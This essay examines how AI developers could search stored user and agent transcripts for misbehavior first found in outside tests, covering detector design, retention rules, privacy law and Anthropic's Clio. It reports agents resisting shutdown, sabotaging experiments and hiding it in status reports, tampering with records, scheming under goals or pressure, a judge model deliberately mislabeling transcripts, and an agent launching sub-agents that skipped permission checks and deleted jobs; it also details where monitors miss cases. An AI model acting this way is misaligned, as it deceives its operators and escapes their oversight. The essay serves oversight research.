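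In California, the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). Legislators and the governor can see them, though companies may have trade secrets removed. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a report on the incidents each year from January 1, 2027. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that this report will be anonymized and aggregated. Confidentiality may lead companies to report more freely, but the public will not be able to tell whether a low count reflects few incidents or few searches.

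A rule that removed the incentive would require developers to report on their searches as well as their incidents. In a letter of September 2, 2026, Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked OpenAI how often its models had acted outside their authorized limits inside the company during the past year, and how many of those events it had disclosed. He also asked how OpenAI could tell whether it had identified every unauthorized action in the Hugging Face attack. A full answer to that last question would reveal if a developer had barely searched, but a letter from one member of Congress does not compel an answer.

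The EU could use Model Reports to require companies to disclose these searches regularly. Signatories to its code of practice must generally update the reports at least every six months for their most capable models, and the AI Office could ask each company to state how many sessions it searched, over what period and for which behaviors.

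## Turning the finding into something that can be searched for

Before searching, a developer needs a search description, which is a definition of the behavior that a program or a reader can check against a stored transcript. It covers the conditions that provoked the behavior and the observable acts that followed. The outside group's report is a poor guide on its own because it describes one fictional company with invented staff and file names, and no customer's session will look quite like that.

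### Conditions and acts

In the invented example, the conditions are that the agent needed a reviewer's approval, the reviewer refused, and the agent had permission to edit the log that recorded the refusal. The acts are changing the entry, continuing the task, and perhaps telling the customer that the reviewer had agreed. The tool calls, if the developer kept them, should include the refusal, the command that rewrote the log, and the step that should not have happened. A good description also lists what does not count, such as a correction that the customer requested.

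Real findings can be split in the same way.

| Finding | Conditions | Observable acts |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown (Palisade) | The agent learns that it is about to be stopped and can edit whatever stops it | It alters the script or command, or keeps working after the stop |
| Sabotaging an experiment (Lynch and colleagues) | The agent objected to an instruction, someone overruled it, and it can still change the files involved | It changes an input or script and leaves this out of its status report |
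| Tampering with company records (Lynch and colleagues) | A user asks the agent to tidy a financial record that outsiders are questioning | It deletes or relabels an entry |

In the sabotage scenario that Lynch and colleagues built, Gemini 3.1 Pro could swap in a file of zeros because the training job loaded a local file without comparing it with the approved one. That act is specific to the scenario, so a search could look for any agent that replaced an approved input shortly before a job ran and did not mention it.

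A single test rarely establishes which of its conditions mattered. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) varied conditions separately across 400 simulated tasks. With neither a long-term goal nor pressure, four models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone, such as a warning that failure would lead to replacement, added only 2 to 8 percentage points. An explicit long-term goal, such as securing its own continued use, raised the rates to between 74% and 81%. The absolute rates mean little, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed. Still, the comparison is a reason not to build a search description around the most dramatic condition. The pattern may not hold for every behavior, since in Anthropic's blackmail study the threat of replacement was enough to lead several models to blackmail.

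### How many cases to expect

The conditions also allow a rough forecast:

*expected cases = sessions × share of sessions that meet the conditions × rate of the behavior under those conditions*

Suppose the hypothetical developer finds that 1 in 100,000 of its 50 million stored sessions, or 500 sessions, had both a refused step and an editable log. At the tested rate of 12%, about 60 of those would contain an altered log.

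The developer can count the sessions and often the conditions, but it has to take the rate from the test. Chance variation in the 100 test runs alone means the rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%, so the forecast for the 500 sessions ranges from 35 cases to 100. The wording of customers' instructions could matter as much. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 falsified a log in 3.4% of runs when its instructions stated a goal mildly and in 21% when they stated it strongly, for example by adding that nothing else mattered. Those rates would give 17 or 105 cases in the 500 sessions.

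Forecasts based on real conversations can also be wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had newer models write new replies to private ChatGPT conversations, as Sheahan and Carroll did with public ones, and compared the failure rates with those after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But for a behavior they call calculator hacking, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and found 35.2, apparently because their simulated environment differed from the real one.

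A fictional company differs much more from real use. Even if the tested rate were off by only a factor of five, the true number of cases could be 12 or 300 instead of the forecast 60. The forecast helps a developer decide how many people to assign and, later, how much to conclude from a search that finds nothing, but it can't replace the search.

### Why to search for the conditions first

Searching all 50 million sessions for altered logs would flag many harmless ones, because agents edit logs for many legitimate reasons and even a good detector makes mistakes. Suppose a detector flags 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. The table shows its results, assuming the forecast of 60 cases is right.

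| Transcripts searched | True cases flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test set of 100 true cases and 100 harmless sessions | 80 | 1 | 99% |
| All 50 million sessions | 48 | about 500,000 | 0.01% |
| The 500 sessions that meet the conditions | 48 | about 4 | 92% |

The detector is equally good in each row. Precision is much lower in the full search because harmless sessions outnumber true cases by almost a million to one, and nobody could read half a million flagged transcripts to find 48. With only 500 sessions, staff could read them all if contracts allowed it, and would probably find most of the 12 cases the detector missed. They would also learn how often the model had the opportunity to alter a log and did not, so they could calculate a rate.

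A search that starts with the conditions finds only cases in situations that someone thought to describe. The models in *SchemeArena* sometimes schemed even without a goal or pressure. To catch some of the cases this search misses, a developer can also search a random sample of all sessions for the act alone, though this will produce many false alarms.

### Hobbhahn's method

Hobbhahn's March 2025 proposal was to look for covert behavior of any kind, without a particular outside finding in mind. It is still the clearest published description of how to build the detectors, and its steps are roughly as follows.

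1. Start with staff sessions that anyone in the company may read. If the company has not stored enough, collect them for a few weeks until there are at least a million.
2. Draw about 10,000 transcripts and try out simple word lists on them. Apollo had noticed that OpenAI's o1 often used the word "sabotage" when it schemed, so Hobbhahn suggested about ten words of that sort.
3. Have cheap, fast judge models score the same transcripts from 1 to 100. Compare many prompts, long and short, abstract and specific, and use examples from published experiments to calibrate the scores. Researchers he supervised had tried more than 100 prompts.
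4. Redraw the 10,000 a few times and always keep the most worrying transcripts, so that the set comes to include at least some borderline cases.
5. Run the best detectors on more of the data, including sessions that few employees may open. Someone who already has access to those sessions checks what the detectors flag.
6. Read the highest-scoring transcripts from each detector. If even those look harmless, stop and repeat the exercise in a few months. Otherwise, work out why the model acted as it did and count how often it happened.

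A score has an advantage over a yes-or-no label because readers can start with the highest-scoring transcripts and stop when the transcripts become harmless. The set from the fourth step is useful only for tuning. Suspicious transcripts are deliberately overrepresented in it, so it can't be used to estimate a rate.

In summer 2024, Hobbhahn would have guessed that the behavior occurred in something like one in a million ordinary sessions. By March 2025, after several experiments on scheming, he thought the rate might be higher, perhaps one in 10,000. He had no measurements from real use, and he was counting any covert action against a user's or developer's wishes, which is much broader than falsifying a log. The guesses do explain the size of his samples. At one in 10,000, a random batch of 10,000 transcripts has about a 37% chance of containing no cases. At one in a million, the chance is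 99%. A million transcripts would contain about 100 cases at the higher rate and one at the lower.

A developer that starts from an outside finding has to adapt the second step. If only 1 session in 100,000 meets the conditions, a random batch of 10,000 will probably contain none. The developer would do better to draw the batch from sessions that meet some of the conditions, such as all sessions with an approval step, whether or not the reviewer refused.

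Shaffer Shane and colleagues used a similar sequence of steps on public posts. They used word lists to collect 3,391,950 posts from the social network X that contained an image or a link to a shared chat. An inexpensive model, told to include anything doubtful, kept 183,420 of them. A stronger model, told to choose the lower score when unsure, left 895 credible reports, which the researchers merged into 698 separate incidents. Private transcripts can also be scored at this scale. Williams and colleagues used judge models to analyze about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

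### Measuring recall and precision

Staff can estimate precision fairly easily by reading a sample of the flagged transcripts and working out what share are true cases. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many cases were missed, so the developer has to run the detector on transcripts where the answer is already known.

The outside researchers have such transcripts. In the invented example, they hold 12 runs in which the model altered the log and 88 in which it was in the same position and left the log alone. The 88 can be used to test whether the detector reacts to the act or only to the situation. With only 12 positives, a detector that flagged all of them could still have a true recall as low as about 76%.

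The developer should ask the researchers for more than they published, including runs from earlier versions of the scenario, runs with different wording, and the labels and instructions they gave their judge. It should also ask when and from which accounts they ran the test, so that it doesn't count their runs as real use. Some researchers have already published everything, such as Lynch and colleagues, who released all 260 runs of their fraud scenario. Their judge found tampered records in 119 of them, but since the judge is a model, people should check a sample of its labels before relying on them.

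Planted examples can supply the rest. A developer instructs a model to misbehave during an ordinary task, deletes that instruction from the transcript and mixes the result in with harmless sessions. Storf, Barton-Cooper, Hobbhahn and colleagues tested this approach in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026). They used 2,000 artificial transcripts, half of them showing scheming, to choose detectors. They then tested these on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments. In half of those, the agent had carried out a secret side task such as disabling a log. The best combinations of prompt and judge model scored about 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.1 is guessing.

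Further tuning on the artificial transcripts mostly brought no gain and sometimes made the detectors worse, because they began to fit quirks of the artificial data. A developer should therefore try a modest number of prompts, choose the best, and keep the outside group's transcripts for the final measurement. The score also somewhat overstates the detectors' performance. It covers false alarm rates up to 20%, and a 20% rate would produce 10 million false alarms in 50 million sessions. The researchers also left out runs in which the agent attempted its side task and failed, but a developer would want to find those too.

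A monitor's measured recall depends on how obvious the test examples are, so a test set of only blatant cases can hide poor performance on borderline ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it published tests of the monitor it uses on its own staff's coding agents. Recall was 100% and 99.1% on two collections of constructed sabotage. On real transcripts, it was 97.6% for 21 that OpenAI had rated 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 4, but 69% for 63 borderline ones.

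The test set should also contain harmless transcripts, because a rule that flags everything has perfect recall. Ruan and colleagues report that their judge model had 100% recall against human labels, with accuracy and precision both at 83.03%. Those figures can occur together only if the judge flagged every harmless transcript in the sample.

Judge models can also disagree. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) had two of them score the same Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts for misreporting in long agent sessions. Claude Opus 5 never gave a score above 4, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 17 scores of 5 or more, typically to transcripts in which Opus 5 had rated the model's conduct admirable. Human readers have to settle such cases, but they disagree too. Two expert reviewers who scored 52 posts for Shaffer Shane and colleagues had an agreement of 0.70,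 where 1 is perfect.

A judge may mislabel a transcript knowingly. Lynch and colleagues showed judge models transcripts in which an agent had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. When warned that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls, compared with 27.8% without the warning. With the warning and a stricter definition, the figure fell to 6.7%, but 75.6% of the answers contained no usable label. Models from other developers erred much less, although the researchers had chosen transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about. A developer can avoid part of this problem by leaving the consequences of a label out of the judge's prompt and adding a judge from another company. The developer should count transcripts without a usable label as unsearched.

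Missed cases also accumulate across stages. If a word list catches 90% of true cases, a cheap model catches 90% of those, and a stronger model catches 80% of the cases that pass both, the whole search finds about 65%. The developer needs to test the entire sequence on the known cases, not just the last model.

### Definitions drawn too closely from the test

A detector can do well on the outside group's transcripts by learning their details. For example, a detector that looks for changed entries in an approval log would miss an agent that deleted the log, or one that left the log alone and falsely told the customer that the reviewer had agreed.

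Real models vary their methods in this way. In other runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro edited the training script and made up the expected results. In a simulated cybersecurity job, it forged a manager's approval for changes. *SchemeArena* includes models that planned to prevent a log entry from being written, which would leave no altered entry to find.

OpenAI tested how much its monitor depends on its definitions by removing the description of each kind of misbehavior from the prompt in turn and rerunning the monitor on cases of that kind. Of the cases the monitor rated at severity 3 with the full prompt, it still rated 95% at severity 2 or higher without the description, but fewer than half at severity 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed most of these cases. A developer can run a similar check on a new search description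 by writing it from some of the known variants and testing it on the others. If recall drops sharply, the description is too narrow, and staff should broaden it or read further down the list of scores.

Some behaviors emerge only over a series of actions. In one scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 gradually equipped a hesitant employee to raise an internal matter with outsiders. Each message was reasonable when read alone, so the researchers had no reliable automated judge for this behavior. OpenAI similarly argues that safeguards for models that work for long periods must consider what outcome a whole sequence of actions is leading toward. For such behavior, the judge needs the complete session, and human readers will have to do more of the judging.

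### Searching without the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, but stored transcripts may omit it, which makes detection harder. OpenAI found that monitors were substantially more informative when they could read the reasoning than when they had access only to actions and final answers. AEI, a US think tank, reports that OpenAI's monitor for deceptive reasoning had 81% precision and 84% recall. Keyword searches may be affected most, since an agent that falsifies a log has little reason to write "sabotage" in the log itself.

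A search can still work on actions alone. Storf and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their detectors, partly because it may not reflect how a model reached its decision. Successful detections often relied on a mismatch between what the agent told the user and what its tools did, or on needlessly complicated code. The detectors tended to miss agents that disclosed a suspicious action but presented it as routine. Ruan and colleagues found covert actions with no sign of scheming in the accompanying reasoning, so a search that relied on reasoning would miss some cases too.

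When no reasoning exists, a search misses every case in which a model planned to misbehave and then did not. In *SchemeArena*, this gap between reasoning and action was widest when the models were under pressure but had no explicit long-term goal. Without the reasoning, it is also harder to tell a mistake from concealment. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini reasoned that canceling the job would alert the team, so it should "intervene subtly". Without that sentence, a reader would have found only a file of zeros and a misleading report, which an ordinary programming error could also have produced.

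## Which records the developer holds and may search

A search can find cases only in sessions that the developer stored and may examine. Both conditions depend on how the customer accessed the model. Suppose the 50 million sessions in the invented example divide like this.

| Channel | Sessions | Can the developer search them? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own app, users who let it use their data | 10 million | Yes |
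| Its own app, users who do not | 5 million | No, because it promised to use these sessions only to run the service and investigate abuse |
| Programming interface, ordinary logging | 10 million | Yes, because its contracts permit safety checks |
| Programming interface, zero data retention | 10 million | No, because it stored nothing |
| Other companies' clouds | 15 million | No, because the cloud providers hold any records |

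The developer can therefore search 20 million sessions, or 40% of the total. Real companies set similar limits, but they differ in how long they keep records and what they may look for.

### Consumer apps

Consumer chat products usually let users decide whether the company may use their conversations to improve its models. When OpenAI replayed old ChatGPT conversations to predict a new model's failures, it analyzed only users who allow this use, citing its privacy policy as the reason (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

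A developer may still hold records from a user who refuses permission. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them. It removed deleted conversations within about 30 days, and did the same with Temporary Chats, which don't appear in the user's history. Anthropic kept conversations for up to five years if the user allowed training and for 30 days otherwise. Google kept Gemini app conversations for 18 months by default and for up to 72 hours if the user had switched off activity history. It could keep conversations for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them.

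All three companies reserved some right to check conversations for abuse or security reasons, regardless of the user's setting. It is unclear whether that right covers searching for the model's own misbehavior. Abuse checks normally look at what the user is trying to do, and a user whose agent falsifies a log has done nothing wrong. A developer could reply that protecting users from its own model is at least as good a reason to check their conversations. The invented developer interprets its promise cautiously and excludes 5 million sessions from its search.

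### Business accounts and the programming interface

Companies keep most records from business customers for a shorter time. In 2025, OpenAI kept API logs for up to 30 days by default to monitor for abuse. Google kept logs from its paid Gemini API for 55 days, and its terms allowed their use only for detecting violations of its usage policy and meeting legal requirements. Someone at Google who wanted to search those logs for an agent's misconduct would have to argue that the search fits one of those uses, or get customers' agreement.

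In business chat products, the customer often chooses how long records are kept. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, for example, chats and files in an organization's Claude workspace follow a retention policy that the organization sets. Two customers with identical agents may therefore leave very different amounts of evidence.

Companies may keep flagged material much longer. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic can keep content that its safety systems flag for up to two years. These older records cover only conduct that the systems were already set up to flag. If that did not include altering approval logs, a developer would have no reason to expect altered logs among the flagged records.

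Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to its most capable models, states that staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it for potential harm, and every access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. A machine search followed by review of the matches fits these rules fairly well. It would be harder to justify having staff read every session in which a reviewer refused a step, including those where the model did nothing wrong.

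### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the developer doesn't store a customer's inputs and outputs after answering. Anthropic offers it to some business customers, subject to approval. It covers the main programming interface and, for qualified accounts, the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* notes that the standard Enterprise plan doesn't include it. It also doesn't cover use through Anthropic's web console, so Anthropic may still hold some sessions from a customer with such an agreement.

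Even under the agreements, Anthropic may store material where it needs to comply with the law or "combat misuse or harm", and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that label content for possible violations of its rules. On the page about Claude Code, the exception includes misuse but not harm. An agent's unprompted tampering with a log is easier to call harm than misuse, so the wording could affect what Anthropic may keep.

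Under zero data retention, the developer can't review past conversations after an outside finding, because it no longer has them. Stored classifier results would help little, because they record only what the classifiers were built to detect at the time. The developer can still run a new detector on future sessions, since automated systems can read a conversation before discarding it.

Anthropic has limited zero data retention since June 9, 2026, by requiring 30 days of retention for Claude Mythos models and others of similar capability, including Claude Fable 5, on every platform that sells them. Anthropic wanted to detect attacks that show up only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Customers could turn on retention for a single workspace and keep the old terms for the rest of their work.

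Some customers refused. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of AI tests, declined to run its verified tests of Claude Fable 5 because it would have had to expose its private questions. Customers who accepted did not necessarily give Anthropic their records, since data on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud stays with the cloud provider.

### Whether enterprise safeguards change what Anthropic can see

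Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system to replace the June rule. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 companies, including large US banks. Customers will be able to store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems will analyze a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. The company plans to introduce the system in phases starting in fall 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention.

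For now, Anthropic again holds no records for these customers. Once the system is running, more evidence will exist than under zero data retention, but much of it will belong to someone other than Anthropic. Anthropic lists attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials among the signals the system looks for. It also cites "autonomous misbehavior" by models as a reason for safeguards, but lists no signal for an agent that deceives its own customer.

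Anthropic could probably add such a signal after an outside finding. The warnings would go to customers, who are best placed to check whether their logs are correct. Anthropic would not automatically learn how many customers received a warning, so it could calculate a rate only if they reported back, and it has not announced a requirement that they do so.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, which the company began testing with early customers in August. The records stay on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI receives a narrowly defined signal without the underlying conversation. OpenAI could count these signals across customers, which Anthropic's design makes difficult, but it could not read a session to find out whether the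 agent had falsified a log or corrected a typo.

In both designs, software must read the conversations even if employees cannot. The companies gave few technical details when they announced the designs, so outsiders could not tell whether either one would let the developer search old records for a newly described behavior.

### Data protection law and confidentiality

Companies also need a legal basis for searching the records they hold. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, which includes many conversations even after software has removed names. It allows six legal bases for using such information, and the most likely for a safety search are the person's consent and the company's "legitimate interests". To rely on its interests, the company must show that the search is necessary and that people's rights do not outweigh those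 interests.

A company must also respect the purpose for which it collected the data. To use old conversations for a new purpose without consent, it has to consider how closely that purpose relates to the original one, what users would expect, how the new use could affect them, how sensitive the data is, and what safeguards apply. A machine search of sessions that had both an approval step and an editable log would be easier to justify on these factors than having staff read a large random sample. Health information and certain other sensitive categories need an additional justification.

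The same law bars a company from keeping personal data longer than it needs to. A developer therefore can't store every conversation indefinitely in case a researcher reports a new problem, but it can argue for a fixed retention period that gives it time to search.

The GDPR may also limit a developer's searches of business records. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on a controller's instructions. A developer is usually the controller for its consumer app, but the customer is usually the controller for business traffic. Anthropic says it is the processor for its own API and for Claude on Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider is the processor. A processor that searched customers' records for its own research would be acting outside its role unless the contract or the customer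 authorized it. A developer that expects to need such searches can ask for that authority in its standard contract.

Other duties of confidentiality can bar the developer's staff from reading records even when data protection law would allow it. Regulated companies told Anthropic that any human reviewer had to be one of their own employees, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety. The developer can send these customers the search description and ask them to run the search on any logs they keep.

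### Internal access rules

A company's own privacy controls can also slow an investigation. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on three infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. Anthropic's privacy and security controls limited how and when engineers could look at users' conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. This protected users but kept engineers from examining the faulty exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Anthropic asked users to keep sending reports.

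Users noticed those bugs and complained. A customer whose agent quietly changes a refusal to an approval may not notice, so engineers would have no feedback. A developer could avoid some of the delay by deciding in advance who may authorize a search, which staff may open matches and how quickly they must do so.

### Retention rules can change suddenly

In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their conversations. The obligation to keep new logs ended that September.

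For several months, OpenAI held conversations that it had told users it would delete. It said it stored them separately, could use them only to meet its legal obligations, and limited access to a small legal and security team. A developer can therefore hold more records than it is allowed to search.

The order also shows customers that the law can prevent a company from keeping a promise to delete data. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said whether a court could reach logs on a customer's own servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. Some customers may respond by refusing to keep any logs, which would leave even less to search.

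### What OpenAI's study left out

The ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 that Williams and colleagues analyzed are poor evidence about the agents that outside researchers usually test. The main study excluded conversations from employees and from users who had not allowed use of their data, as well as Temporary Chats and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. It also excluded conversations with file attachments, because the researchers' software could not process them. They caution that their estimates best represent this "filtered slice" of traffic.

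These exclusions remove most of the places where the misbehavior found in outside tests could occur. An agent needs access to a company's systems to alter its approval log, sabotage an experiment or leak confidential files, and businesses typically give it that access through the programming interface, an enterprise account or a coding tool. Excluding attachments matters too, because a person might upload a financial record and ask the model to tidy it. A study that found no tampering in the remaining conversations would have covered mostly chats in which the model had no record to tamper with.

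The researchers chose these limits for a study of how well they could predict failures, so the limits don't show that OpenAI can't search the other channels. OpenAI already checks some business customers' agents for misaligned actions through its Responses API. It can also find agent data when it needs it, as the researchers did when they used 120,000 agent sessions from OpenAI's own employees for a separate test.

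Hobbhahn suggests starting with employees' sessions, which the company can search without an outside customer's permission. Such a search could show that a behavior occurs outside tests. But staff at an AI company mostly use agents for coding and research, and they know how the models tend to fail, so finding nothing would reveal little about an agent handling approvals at an insurance company.

### Gaps in the company's own records

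Even a company's own staff may lack a complete record of what its agents did. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the company's internal use of models up to July 15. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, lists how much of that traffic Anthropic's automated monitors processed: 25% of the consequential tool calls made through common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal interface traffic with signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of most of the rest. One monitor processed the written reasoning of common agents without sampling, but it received only the model's output, without the instructions.

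A monitor that reads such a small sample will miss most cases, but a later search could still find them if the company kept the transcripts the monitor skipped.

A missing log is harder to remedy. The risk report describes a case in which Anthropic neither logged nor monitored an employee's use of AI. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of those deleted many other jobs. Anthropic learned of this from the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because no record exists.

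Another failure in the same report had a better outcome because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors ran without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged, but Anthropic could still use a newer model to search the transcripts.

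Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) treated the lack of warning signs after release as evidence that earlier models did not have dangerous, consistently pursued goals. That claim, like "not seen" in 2025, is only as strong as the records behind it. Anthropic conceded that a misaligned model might act only in ways that would go unnoticed for months, though it thought this very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi is more skeptical in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointing out that Anthropic did not notice its models' break-ins during tests until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

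Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, says that monitoring now covers most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the sampling rates in the risk report may be out of date. Any earlier traffic that Anthropic did not log still cannot be searched.

### How many cases remain within reach

The invented developer can search 20 million sessions. If the 500 sessions with both a refused step and an editable log were spread evenly across its channels, the searchable sessions would include 200 of them and about 24 of the 60 altered logs in the forecast.

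They are unlikely to be spread evenly, because few people using a consumer app have a reviewer who approves their agent's work. Suppose all 500 came from the programming interface and other companies' clouds, which together account for 35 million sessions. The 10 million logged interface sessions would then contain about 143 of them and about 17 altered logs. For this behavior, the developer could search 29% of the relevant use rather than 40%. The share could be smaller, because the banks and hospitals that ask for zero data retention are also likely to require approvals.

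These figures assume that the developer kept its interface logs for 90 days. If it deleted them after 30, only about 3.3 million logged sessions would remain when the outside group published its test. They would include about 48 of the relevant sessions and about six altered logs. The developer would lose another 111,000 of those sessions each day it debated whether to search.

The developer should therefore first save the relevant records. Where its terms permit, it can copy the sessions that contain an approval step and an editable log before the deletion date, keep the copies for a fixed period, and restrict who can open them. Saving a few hundred sessions is much easier to defend than suspending deletion for everyone, and it gives the developer time to decide how staff should examine them.

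## Tools that analyse use without people reading conversations

After the developer saves the relevant sessions, a person or a program has to read them. Several AI companies have built privacy-preserving analysis systems, mostly to learn what people use chatbots for or to predict how a new model will behave. A developer that wants to use one of these systems to follow up an outside finding needs to know which cases it would miss.

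### How Clio works

Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to study how people use its Claude models. It turns a sample of conversations into a browsable set of topics (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

1. Clio records several attributes of each conversation. A program counts simple ones, such as the number of turns. A small, cheap model supplies the others by answering a question such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" in at most two sentences.
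2. Another model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups the answers whose numbers are close together.
3. A larger model reads 50 answers from each group, along with 50 similar answers from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description that set the group apart.
4. Claude sorts the groups into broader categories, and repeats this until thousands of groups fit under a few dozen headings.
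5. Staff browse the result as a map or a tree. They can color the groups by another attribute, such as language.

Clio applies four privacy safeguards. In the first step, Clio prompts the model to leave out names, locations, contact details and all other proper nouns. After the second step, it discards any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts. In the third, the prompt again forbids private information. Another model then scores each description for privacy, and Clio removes those that fail. The fourth step has no safeguard of its own, but it works from the titles and descriptions, not the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a person or a small organization, such as a business with 15 employees.

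They tested both the accuracy of the groups and the privacy of the descriptions.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Sorting 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages into 20 known topics | 94% correct, against 5% for guessing |
| The same with 19,488 artificial conversations on 18 harmful topics | 84% correct |
| People checking the summaries of 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
| People checking the titles of 183 groups | 97% accurate |
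| The privacy-scoring model on 1,237 examples with known answers | 98% correct |
| Private information in a sample of 5,000 real conversations | About 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries, none of the group descriptions |

Most of the errors in the summaries came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests. This matters for a misbehavior search because an agent session can run to hundreds of steps, and a two-sentence summary could easily omit one altered log entry.

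The system is cheap for short chats. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that it costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so the 20 million sessions that the hypothetical developer may search would cost about $9,800. Their estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for model use) per conversation. If agent sessions averaged 100,000 tokens, reading them all at the same price would cost about $500,000. The developer can avoid most of that cost by first using technical records to pick out sessions with an approval step.

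Anthropic has since used Clio on more than four million conversations to study which economic tasks people do with Claude, according to *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, according to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026). In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot program that lets outside researchers run studies on Claude usage data and published the resulting summaries.

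### Why a rare case disappears

Clio's minimum group size stops it from describing something that only one or two people did, which may be what an investigator following up an outside finding is looking for. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but consequential behavior, such as a single example of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

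Suppose 143 of the invented developer's logged interface sessions include both a refused step and an editable log, and the agent altered the log in 17 of them. Tamkin and colleagues do not give their minimum group size, but Annamalai and colleagues use 50 conversations as an example. With that minimum, Clio would discard the group of 17 before anyone saw it. With a minimum of 15, Clio would keep the group only if the sessions came from enough different customers. If all 17 came from one insurance company, the rule about accounts would still remove them.

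Clio would probably not group the 17 sessions together. It usually groups conversations by what the user requested, so it would place these among thousands of ordinary requests to process claims or invoices. The developer can have it group them by something else, such as what the agent did after a reviewer refused a step, but Tamkin and colleagues warn that the grouping works poorly for rare topics and for conversations that do not fit one category.

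A developer can avoid much of this by counting conversations instead of grouping them. Clio can first check every conversation against a yes-or-no question. Anthropic used this before the 2024 US elections to pick out conversations about politics and voting. In October 2024, after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer, it ran Clio on conversations that used this ability. The hypothetical developer could select the 143 sessions in the same way and have a judge model check each for an altered log. A detector that catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag about 15. Staff would then know, without seeing any customer's records, that the behavior probably occurs in real use, but not which of the 15 were false alarms or which customers to warn.

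### Clio with the safeguards removed

Anthropic's safety staff use Clio differently from its researchers.

| | Research use | Safety use |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups | Discarded | Kept |
| Final privacy check | Yes | No |
| Link to individual accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, and sometimes the public | A small number of authorized staff |
| Traffic | Consumer conversations | Also some use of Anthropic's own programming interface |

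When a group looks suspicious, designated staff read the conversations in it. In one case, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the staff concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. The staff do not let the software ban anyone by itself, because a group can include people who have done nothing wrong.

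This version could keep a single altered log, but people would then have to read customers' records. Privacy would depend on limiting how many people read them and how many transcripts they open. That seems reasonable for 15 flagged sessions, since a person has to tell a falsified log from a corrected typo before anyone warns a customer. The abuse cases that Tamkin and colleagues describe all concern users who broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic would still have to decide whether its terms allow the same access when the model misbehaved.

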